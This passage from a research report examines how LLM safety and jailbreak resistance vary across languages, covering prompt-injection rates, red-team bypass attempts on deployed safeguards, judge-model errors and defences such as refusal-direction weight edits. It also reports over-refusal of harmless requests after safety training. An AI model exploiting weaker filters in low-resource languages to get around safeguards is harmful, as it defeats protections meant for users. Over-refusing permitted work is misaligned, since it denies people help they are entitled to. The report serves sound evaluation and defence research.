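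Any extra text might unsettle a model, so a claim about one particular string also needs a comparison with random tokens. The earlier test of a suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat included that comparison, but only in English. A convincing test of transfer would need all of these checks:

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The filter was already weak in that language | Ask the same requests without the string |
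| Any extra text would have the same effect | Add random tokens of the same length |
| The translation changed the request | Have native speakers compare it with the original |
| The model misunderstood or wrote gibberish | Count such answers separately |
| The judge model made errors | Have people grade a sample in each language |
| The result is due to chance | Use more requests and repeat each one |

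### The joint test by government institutes

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere ran into most of these problems in a joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (January 2026). They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A judge model graded the answers first, and then people graded them. Both models are several generations old, and the paper labels their results A and B but doesn't identify which model is which.

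The main measure was acceptability, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. Human graders rated 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's as acceptable, averaged over the languages. Both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. But on privacy, acceptability in English was about 8 points lower than in the best language for Model A and 14 points lower for Model B.

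Protection was weakest against prompt injection, in which part of the text tries to make the model ignore its instructions, for example to reveal a password. Acceptability in this category fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. Japan's institute also ran its own tests and found these success rates for the injections:

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
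| Model 1 | 26.3% | 63.7% |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% |

With 251 prompts per language, the gap is about nine standard errors for Model 1 and two and a half for Model 2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, although many of the prompts used similar techniques and were not fully independent. The Korean results support the same conclusion. In 127 cases, the injection succeeded in only one of the two languages, which was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29.

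Averages over several kinds of harm can hide gaps between languages. Overall acceptability in French was within about 1 point of English, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on prompt injection and 6 to 8 points better on requests for private information.

None of this measures the transfer of an English string. The institutes translated the prompts, including the injected instructions, so the text changed along with the language. The results also don't include a rate for the same tasks without the injection, so the subtraction in the worked example isn't possible. The institutes also put the system's instructions and the user's text in a single message, though a real product might separate them. That could have made the injections easier in every language.

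### Mistranslated requests

Translation errors can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. One English prompt in the joint exercise asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy". A model that helps someone copy handwriting hasn't necessarily failed to recognise forgery. Another prompt asked for the Spanish translation of the English word "Hello", but the translator changed "Hello" to the Malay "Helo". The model refused, but only because "Helo" isn't an English word.

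Even an accurate translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one if the law differs. The Cantonese grader assessed the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired, so a request meant to test copyright protection no longer asked for anything illegal.

Translation errors distort comparisons between languages more than the measured effect of a string, because researchers can use the same faulty translation with and without the string. But the errors don't cancel completely. If 20 of 100 translated requests have become harmless, the string can cause bypasses only on the other 80. A string that gets past the filter on 10% of harmful requests would then raise the measured bypass rate by 8 percentage points instead of 10.

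### Gibberish and answers in the wrong language

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't give a useful answer to it. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant responses in only 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) shows that the resulting scores can be misleading. The unsafe-response rate of Aya 101, a multilingual model from Cohere, was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. The paper attributes this apparent safety advantage, and smaller ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, to poor comprehension. GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%). Poor comprehension doesn't explain every case where a model appears safer outside English, since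 Koyejo and colleagues found few signs of it in Grok's answers.

One remedy is to give the judge a third option. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had its judge label answers safe, unsafe or invalid, with "invalid" covering irrelevant answers and text that didn't form a natural sentence. Researchers must then decide whether to include invalid answers when calculating rates, and that choice can make an effect appear where there is none. The next example is also invented.

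| | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | 40 | 20 |
| Gibberish | 50 | 70 |
| Unsafe share of all answers | 10% | 10% |
| Unsafe share of valid answers | 20% | 33% |

The string has turned 20 refusals into gibberish and produced no extra harmful answers, yet the rate of harmful answers among valid ones has risen by 13 percentage points. This could happen in practice, since adversarial strings are often gibberish and may confuse a model that is already weak in a language. In the Aalborg thesis, 94% of Vicuna's answers in Bengali were too ambiguous to classify.

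Leaving out failed answers also makes languages harder to compare. Neuwinger and colleagues report that Apertus 70B gave harmful answers to 9.0% of the requests they could score in Amharic and 20.6% in Bulgarian. But the model fell into repetitive loops on most Amharic prompts. The remaining answers were not a random sample, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model is safer in Amharic.

In the joint exercise, the graders handled irrelevant answers inconsistently. Answers were supposed to be relevant to count as acceptable, but the Telugu grader marked many as harmless because they were irrelevant. Some of the safety recorded in Telugu therefore came from failures to understand the question.

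The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English. When a whole product is tested, a guard model that screens such answers is processing English, so a test of "Telugu" safety may provide little evidence of how the guard handles Telugu.

### Errors by the judge model

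The share of cases in which the judge model and the human graders disagreed varied widely in the joint exercise:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Four languages, including English | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge made errors in Japanese, which has plenty of training text, so its errors were not confined to low-resource languages. Some disagreements were also not about safety. The French graders agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more often about whether it was a refusal.

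For Japanese, the institutes published a breakdown of the errors on 400 answers from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |

The human graders also rejected every answer that the judge rejected, but the judge missed about half of the unacceptable answers from Model 1 and nearly two-thirds of those from Model 2. As a result, the measured rate of unacceptable answers for Model 1 was 10% instead of 20%.

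Comparing results with and without a string does not remove this kind of error. Let r be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels unsafe. Then:

- measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)
- measured effect of a string = (r − f) × true effect

For Model 1 in Japanese, r is 0.51 and f is 0, so a string that added 10 points would appear to add about 5. If the judge caught every unsafe answer in English, a string with equal effects in both languages would look about half as effective in Japanese. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same with and without the string, which may not be true if the string changes the style of the answers.

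In all languages, disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. It could also rate similar content differently. For example, it flagged a Farsi story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition for endorsing illegal weapons, but did not flag the English version, in which the hero had a Western name instead of an Afghan one.

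Such errors can make languages look more alike than they are. In an early summary of the exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated results seemed fairly comparable across languages, but that human reviewers then found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

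Human grades have errors too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Only one person graded the Telugu answers. In the Japanese study, graders could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had labelled it. This may have drawn their grades towards the judge's, in which case the true disagreement between graders and judge would be larger.

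Some researchers translate answers into English before grading them, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of refusal directions, but translation introduces errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared harm labels for 163 Igbo answers with labels for their English translations. The labels agreed in only 72.4% of cases. Translation changed 31 labels from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, which raised the harmful share from 46.6% to 57.1%. A reader of Igbo would have to check whether the translations revealed harm that the judge couldn't recognise in Igbo or made vague answers sound more specific.

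*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) took several precautions against these problems. Its judge came from a different model family from both the translator and the models under test, and graded each answer against the original English request. The judge therefore didn't have to understand a translated request, although it could wrongly penalise a harmless reply to a mistranslated one. The researchers also checked that the models answered at least 94.6% of safety requests in the right language. Even with these precautions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English but 69.5% in Turkish.

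### The 79-language study

Another way to allow for existing weakness is to look only at requests that a model answers safely in English. Migone (2026) did this in *Global Security Blind Spots* for ten widely used models, tested in English and 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests answered safely in English got an unsafe answer after translation.

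The paper appears to come from a study that Welo Data began publicising in November 2025. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) also describes ten models and 78 low-resource languages, and gives the full report's title as *Global Security Blind Spots*. The company's announcement lists David Harper as lead author, but the file name of a later Welo Data release (2026) contains Migone's name. Welo Data has a commercial interest in the finding that safety in English doesn't carry over, because it sells multilingual training data for AI and its account of the study ends with an offer to evaluate readers' models.

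Welo Data's interest in the results doesn't make them wrong, but it makes the method more important. Welo Data used commercial translation software, had people check samples of the translations, and graded the answers automatically. It reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but doesn't give error rates by language. The errors in Japanese and Igbo show that an overall agreement figure isn't enough for 79 languages.

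Counting only requests that the model answered safely in English excludes those it already answered unsafely, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance. Suppose that, in any language, a model always answers 50 of 100 requests safely and answers each of the other 50 unsafely half the time. Asked once in English, it would answer about 75 safely, including about 25 of the second 50. After translation, it would answer about half of those 25 unsafely, giving a bypass rate of about 17% even though language has no effect. Asking the same 75 requests again in English would also give about 17%, which would show that translation wasn't the cause. How much of Migone's 21.9% to 44.4% is due to chance depends on how consistently each model answers in English.

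The measure also counts changes in only one direction. In the Korean injection tests, it would include the 98 cases in which the attack succeeded only in Korean but leave out the 29 in which it succeeded only in English. This is reasonable for estimating how often translation helps someone whose English request has failed, but it can't show whether a model is less safe overall in another language.

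Migone found that the ranking of the models was unstable. Nine of the ten changed position across three ways of conditioning on English safety, even though the answers were the same and all three methods were meant to estimate the same quantity. An invented example with two models shows how this can happen:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered safely in English | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 27 (30%) | 15 (25%) |
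| Requests both models answered safely in English | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 12 (20%) | 15 (25%) |

Model A looks worse than Model B when each is scored on its own set of requests, because that comparison counts 30 requests against Model A that Model B had already failed in English. Model A looks better when both are scored on the same set. A buyer who wanted the model that best resists translated requests could choose either one, depending on which comparison they used.

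The pattern across languages is also uncertain. Welo Data reported that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the unsafe-response rate in the Indo-European group were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41% to 45%. The company suggested that the difference reflected how much data was available in each language. Migone later found that the order of the language families was broadly similar across models but was confounded with degenerate translations, so the families that look least safe may partly be those with the worst translations. The order did vary somewhat between models, and this variation remained after every control Migone applied, which is better evidence that the models themselves handle these languages differently.

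## What tests of deployed chatbots show

Researchers who test an open model, as the government institutes did with Mistral Large and Gemma 2, know what instructions it received and can repeat the test later on the same version. People who test a commercial chatbot usually can't do either. The chatbot's answers depend on the company's instructions and filters as well as the model. Tests of these products are closer to what people experience when they use a chatbot in Hindi or Persian, but they reveal less about why a chatbot failed. Few of these tests are known to have used adversarial strings.

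### How a product differs from its model

Before a conversation starts, the company usually gives the model a system prompt, which contains instructions on how to behave. This prompt and the filters around the model can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's May 2026 system card (a report on pre-release testing) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test of how often models could reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 78.8% of tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in 73.1%. With safeguards, the figures were 1.0% and 7.1%. Testing the models only without safeguards would have made Opus 4.8 look riskier, even though Opus 4.7 succeeded about seven times as often with safeguards in place.

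A chatbot may not answer with the model that the tester selected. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the filter that makes the switch recognised fewer dangerous requests in Hindi than in English, Opus 4.8 would answer more of the English requests and Fable 5 more of the Hindi ones. A comparison of the two languages would then partly be a comparison of the two models.

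Deployed chatbots also change quickly. Anthropic says it often changes its system prompts and keeps refining its other safeguards. It replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September and then with version 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

If a company updates its chatbot during a test, the effect of the update can be mistaken for an effect of language. Suppose an adversarial string raises a chatbot's unsafe-response rate by 30 percentage points in English on Monday. The company updates a filter on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the string adds only 5 points in Korean. The string would seem to transfer badly, but it might also add only 5 points in English by then. Testers can guard against this error by mixing the languages in random order and repeating some of the English requests at the end.

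### Finding the layer that failed

Because the cause of weaker safety outside English is unclear, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately. An invented example shows how this helps:

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the model alone | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Harmful answers from the product | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
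| Share stopped by the product's other safeguards | 90% | 90% | 40% |

In language A, the model needs better refusal training, while the other safeguards work as well as they do in English. In language B, the other safeguards work less well than in English, but the model itself is just as safe. Someone who saw only the product would find a similar problem in both languages.

Outsiders can rarely fill in the first row for a commercial chatbot. They can get closer to the model through the developer interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their products, but the developer may run filters there too. Such filters may also have affected the MultiJail results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, since Deng and colleagues could test only what OpenAI served.

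The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check judge models separately in each language and to report results by language rather than as a single score. It suggests in-depth testing for high-priority languages and a minimum level of safety for the rest. Tests of bypasses should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose any language, even one that few customers use.

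The brief lists "cross-lingual" jailbreaks as a known pattern of failure and defines them as harmful requests translated into a language where safety training is weak. The term can mislead a reader interested in adversarial strings, because these requests exploit an existing weakness in the filter and do not involve transferring a string.

### Anthropic's results by language

Developers' own tests are much larger than most outside ones, but they often leave out languages or combine their results. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless answers to 98.76% of harmful requests in a shortened, English-only test. By the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the standard test covered seven languages, and the system card gave separate results for each. The table converts these results into the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, and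 adds the share of harmless requests refused. Sonnet 4.5 is an earlier model.

| Language | Sonnet 4.5: harmful answers | Sonnet 4.5: over-refusal | Opus 4.6: harmful answers | Opus 4.6: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.04% | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.09% | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.09% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.06% | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.13% | 0.22% | 1.06% |
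| Chinese | 2.66% | 0.14% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.08% | 0.28% | 0.82% |

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English, but its Opus 4.6 was least safe in English, so models from the same company can differ in whether English is safer than other languages. Opus 4.6 gave the fewest harmful answers in Arabic and Hindi, but it also refused the most harmless requests in those languages. Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages.

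All of these rates are low, and the card omits the margins of error for individual languages. An outside tester could easily miss such differences. With 100 requests per language, the tester would expect about one harmful answer from Opus 4.6 in English and none in Arabic. The tester would need about 700 requests in each language for the difference between those two rates to equal two standard errors.

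The test also leaves out the languages in which other researchers have found the largest gaps, such as Yoruba and Swahili. Anthropic also ran a harder test on Opus 4.6, with 70,000 harmful requests, all in English and some reworded to hide their purpose. The model gave harmless answers to 99.18% of them. The company has since retired that test because recent models scored close to the maximum.

Later system cards cover the same seven languages but merge their results into one figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model gave harmful answers to 3.66% of harmful requests sent through the developer interface. If each language had the same number of requests, the rate could be about 3.7% in every language, or 1% in six and about 20% in the seventh. Anthropic published the card 17 days after the Frontier Model Forum advised against single scores.

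These tests measure responses without an adversarial string, so they supply only the starting rate for judging a string's effect.

### The Claude app and the developer interface

Since May 2026, Anthropic has reported results for its models both through the developer interface with no system prompt and with the Claude app's system prompt. Of the three cards, the September one for Fable 5.1 shows the largest difference in harmful answers between the two setups.

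| Model | Harmful answers: interface | Harmful answers: app | Over-refusal: interface | Over-refusal: app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.02% | 0.83% | 0.36% | 0.49% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

The app's instructions appear to have prevented more than 90% of Fable 5.1's harmful answers, but also to have caused a few unnecessary refusals. For Opus 5, the instructions may not explain the whole difference between the app and the interface, because the model always reasons before answering in the app, while the interface figure combines results with and without reasoning.

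Anthropic grades these tests strictly. Many of the Fable 5.1 answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but still included procedural details. The rates are therefore not comparable with those from a study that counts only full compliance.

Anthropic ran both versions without the real-time classifiers and monitoring that it uses in practice, so the app figures don't describe the complete product. The comparison isolates the effect of the instructions, but it can't show whether the classifiers are weaker in some languages. Because the cards combine results across languages, they also don't show whether the instructions help as much in Hindi as in English.

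Anthropic tests its classifiers separately on requests for help with cyberattacks. In that test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful examples. The published result combines several kinds of harm and isn't broken down by language, so it doesn't show whether bypasses transfer from English to other languages.

Comparing results from different cards is risky even for the same model. The rate of harmful answers for Fable 5 in the app was 1.49% in July's card and 0.46% in September's. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests, but the rate for the developer interface was 3.06% both times, so a change to the app's instructions may also have contributed. In May, the company had replaced the judge model for these tests with a newer version of Claude that was more likely to detect moderate violations. Comparing Opus 4.1's English result with a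 later result in seven languages would therefore also measure several of these changes.

### Persian and English answers from four chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested chatbots as ordinary users encounter them. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok questions in English and Persian about the war and about Jews. ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published that July, reports that all four chatbots identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English.

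Nearly every English answer from Gemini accepted that Iran spreads antisemitism, while the Persian answers rarely did. The researchers also asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", using a common derogatory adjective in the Persian version. Gemini's English answers identified the word as antisemitic, but its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. ADL suggests that Persian training text often contains the word but seldom explains what is wrong with it, and that Persian-speaking annotators may overlook it too.

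The Persian answers were also shorter and less current. ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and several Persian answers discussed the war as a hypothetical event. ADL doesn't know why. The chatbots may have searched the web less often for Persian questions, which would explain both the missing links and the outdated information. In that case, part of the gap came from web search rather than from the model's refusals or a guard model.

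The method can support a general impression but not a precise measurement. The researchers translated the Persian answers into English with Gemini, so Gemini was translating its own answers, and the difference between a firm rejection and a hedged one can depend on a few words. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 answers and some of the answers the report discusses. Even if all 20 translations in the sample were accurate, as many as 14% of the full set could plausibly contain serious errors. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to summarise the main points of each set of answers and then read every set themselves, but they did not report the share of answers in each language that rejected an antisemitic claim.

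ADL's published account also contains inconsistencies. It gives a total of 800 answers, but eight questions asked ten times in each language on four platforms would produce 640. Ten questions would produce 800, and one appendix table refers to a tenth question. The summary also attributes to Gemini a Persian answer about what American involvement "will most likely include", while the appendix lists an answer with that phrase under Claude. These problems make it harder to check how typical the quoted examples are, but they don't undermine the examples themselves.

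The Claude model in this study was Opus 4.6, which had done almost perfectly in all seven languages of Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible, since a model can reliably refuse to help with a crime in many languages and still respond weakly to a prejudiced question in one of them. Anthropic used requests for harmful help, whereas ADL asked leading questions that a chatbot could reasonably answer. Anthropic's test also did not include Persian.

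The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes weaknesses in a language from weaknesses in cultural knowledge. It cites a challenge in Singapore in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got chatbots to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

ADL's questions contained no adversarial strings, so the results provide no evidence about them, and a vague answer about antisemitism is not a bypass. The results also can't establish the cause. One of Gemini's English replies was a refusal that cited its safety guidelines, but a reader can't tell whether the model or a separate filter produced it. In its press release *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL calls on companies to audit safety across languages, which they could do with access to each layer of their systems.

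### Attempts to break the deployed safeguards

Anthropic also hires outside testers to attack its models with their safeguards in place. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks. On Opus 5, Trajectory Labs completed one of its assigned tasks in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic didn't expect to work widely. On Fable 5.1, the same company sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and found no bypass that worked across tasks. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on only two, both from the second group.

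These results are more relevant to adversarial strings than tests of plain requests are, because the testers were trying to get past the safeguards. But Anthropic gives no results by language and doesn't say how many attempts, if any, used machine-found strings. The tests show that these products resisted skilled attackers for a limited time, but not whether a string that worked in English would also have worked in Swahili. Few attacks succeeded, so there was little to transfer.

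Anthropic ranks bypasses by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many harmful tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them. The second criterion, which Anthropic calls universality, counts tasks rather than languages, so a string that worked in 50 languages on a single task would not rank as universal. It might still be harder to block if the filters were weaker in some of those languages.

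### Reporting failures and withholding prompts

Testers who find a possible bypass usually report it privately to the developer. Anthropic works with contracted testers and runs a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The company reviews the conversations and decides whether each report describes a real failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible bypasses of Fable 5.1. Anthropic concluded that each of the model's answers was of a kind that its policy permits. In four cases, however, the testers eventually obtained a working attack with help from a second, weaker model. Outside reviewers with a stricter definition might have counted those four as failures.

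Testers have good reasons to keep prompts that bypass filters private. Anyone could reuse a published one until the developer blocked it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that test questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves contain dangerous information. Secrecy is harder in multilingual tests because translators, annotation platforms and translation software may also handle the material. Export controls may restrict which foreign experts can read it.

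Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because if the questions end up in training data, a model may do well on them without being safer in general. Translating an old English test doesn't solve this, since a model trained on the English version may also do well on the same questions in Korean. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends protected test sets that developers regularly replace.

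ADL could publish its questions in both languages because they were ordinary. Publishing adversarial strings is harder to justify, but if researchers withhold a string that works in English, nobody else can check whether it works in Korean, and only the developer and its testers have the evidence on transfer. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers publish their methods and overall results but keep the test items private. A company could then report a string's effect in 20 languages without revealing the string. The forum also considers government AI institutes natural partners because they can provide secure facilities and recruit native speakers with the necessary technical knowledge.

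Developers have made only general promises about languages. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, as summarised by the Frontier Model Forum, they recognise a need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. On that wording, a company could keep its promise by building a new test in Amharic, without publishing the results or making its chatbot as safe in Amharic as in English.

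## Whether protections built in English extend to other languages

When researchers disabled safety pathways that a model uses in English, its refusals weakened in other languages too. If languages share the mechanism to that degree, strengthening it in English should also strengthen refusals in the others. Some defences rely on this and strengthen the shared mechanism. Others add training data in particular languages, because their developers doubt that protection learned from English will protect speakers of every language.

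### Strengthening a shared mechanism

The most direct approach is to alter a model so that it leans further towards refusing. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, did this without any training. They calculated a safety direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, using the same subtraction of averages that gives the refusal direction. They then changed every table of weights, W, that adds to the activations passed between layers:

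- new W = W + α × s × w̄ᵀ

Here s is the safety direction, w̄ is the average row of W, and α sets the strength of the change. For a typical input, the extra term pushes the activations towards refusal.

The researchers calculated the direction once from English requests and once from Arabic translations, then tested each altered model on 550 harmful requests in both languages. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

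| Model | Test language | Unaltered | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Yi 6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Yi 6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

Protection carried over in both directions, although Qwen had almost no room to improve. In Yi, the most informative case, English examples raised Arabic refusals by 43 points and Arabic examples by only 16, though the Arabic examples brought English refusals to 100%. Arabic requests probably start further below the level at which Yi refuses than English requests do, as Aziz and colleagues found for low-resource languages in other models.

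In English, the change reduced compliance with harmless requests only slightly, from 99.2% to 95.9% for Llama and from 99.6% to 97.7% for Yi. The study doesn't report these figures for Arabic, where the risk of refusing harmless requests is greater. The push acts on harmless requests too, so if a model scores harmful and harmless requests almost alike, as in the earlier invented example, it will refuse far more harmless ones. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labels answers only as safe or unsafe, so some of Yi's Arabic "refusals" may have been garbled text.

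Training can use the same sharing. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used each model as its own teacher. One copy, the student, receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher copy receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities resemble the teacher's, so nobody has to write example answers in any language.

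Some tokens matter more to a refusal than others, so the researchers weighted them:

- weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9, the weight is 0.72 when the student gives the preferred token a probability of 0.2, and 0.09 when the student gives it a probability of 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on the points where a confident teacher and the student disagree.

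The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Qin and colleagues tested four models on the MultiJail requests in ten languages and counted both harmful and unusable answers as failures. These are the failure rates for two of the models before and after training, in the version where the student writes the practice answers:

| Language | In training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
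|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 2.5% → 0.6% | 13.7% → 1.0% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% → 2.2% | 22.2% → 3.8% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% → 1.3% | 13.3% → 2.2% |
| Thai | No | 10.8% → 1.9% | 9.5% → 1.9% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% → 5.1% | 19.7% → 16.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% → 4.1% | 94.9% → 67.6% |
| Average of ten | | 21.2% → 2.0% | 21.7% → 10.0% |

Llama's improvement in Swahili is the clearest evidence that protection can extend to a language not included in the safety training. Chinese also worked as a source language. When the teacher copy of Qwen3 reasoned in Chinese, the average failure rate after training was 11.8%, only slightly worse than with English.

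Qwen3's high failure rate in Swahili has a different cause. After training, 61.0% of its answers were unusable and only 6.7% were harmful. In one published example, the untrained model misread a request about selling a relative for sex as a question about wedding money. The trained model recognised the harm while reasoning in English, but then wrote an unrelated answer in Swahili. Training had taught the model to recognise harm in Swahili requests but not to write a refusal in Swahili. The published breakdown covers only the trained versions, so it is unclear how many harmful answers the training prevented.

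Another result fits less well with a shared mechanism. Qin and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' method of steering a model along the refusal direction while it runs. The average failure rate rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.5% in Qwen3 and from 21.2% to 22.4% in Llama 3. Abu Shairah and colleagues, by contrast, obtained a large gain in Yi by permanently changing the weights. The two studies used different models and test requests, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Still, finding a shared direction evidently does not guarantee a working defence.

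Self-distillation took 2.1 hours on one graphics processor for Llama 3 and 3.0 hours for Qwen3, compared with about 1.1 hours for ordinary training on example answers. It avoided the estimated cost of generating those answers ($650) or preference pairs ($1,200), but still required translated requests. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test was unchanged at 48.2%, but that test doesn't contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal may still have increased. The trained Llama failed less often (2.0%) than the teacher it was copying (3.8%), possibly because it had learned a broader tendency to refuse.

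### Supplying data for particular languages

Neuwinger and colleagues took the other approach and used the training part of MSafeTemp, which extends 2,000 English requests to 44 languages and adds harmless requests with similar phrasing. They first trained models on example refusals and helpful answers, then applied preference training to pairs of each model's own answers. The table shows the results before training, after the first stage and after both stages, for test requests in up to 60 languages.

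| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

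Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but refused a fifth of harmless requests, up from 2.7%. All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in maths, which the researchers attribute partly to the quality of the general training data they mixed in.

Results on other groups' benchmarks were less favourable. On PolyTox, a multilingual toxicity test, the rate of unsafe output rose from 4.4% to 6.1% for Llama and from 4.7% to 5.8% for the older Apertus. Llama's refusals on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although a judge model classified about a fifth of those requests as harmful. The MSafeTemp test requests come from the same kind of template as the training data, so the models may partly have learned the format.

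Languages missing from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it. This weakens the case for collecting data in every language. It also supports the idea of a shared mechanism, which is unexpected because the dataset was meant to make up for poor transfer from English.

Guard models depend more on local data. HaloGuard, for example, raised many false alarms in Hindi and Thai despite its balanced training data. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses to screen text, including chatbot requests and answers. The filter covers Chinese, Malay, some Tamil and Singlish, the local form of English that mixes in words from the other three. An OpenAI model converts each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier labels the text from those numbers. Retraining the classifier takes less than two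 minutes on an ordinary processor. Its training set has only 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums.

The table compares F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.70 | not supported |
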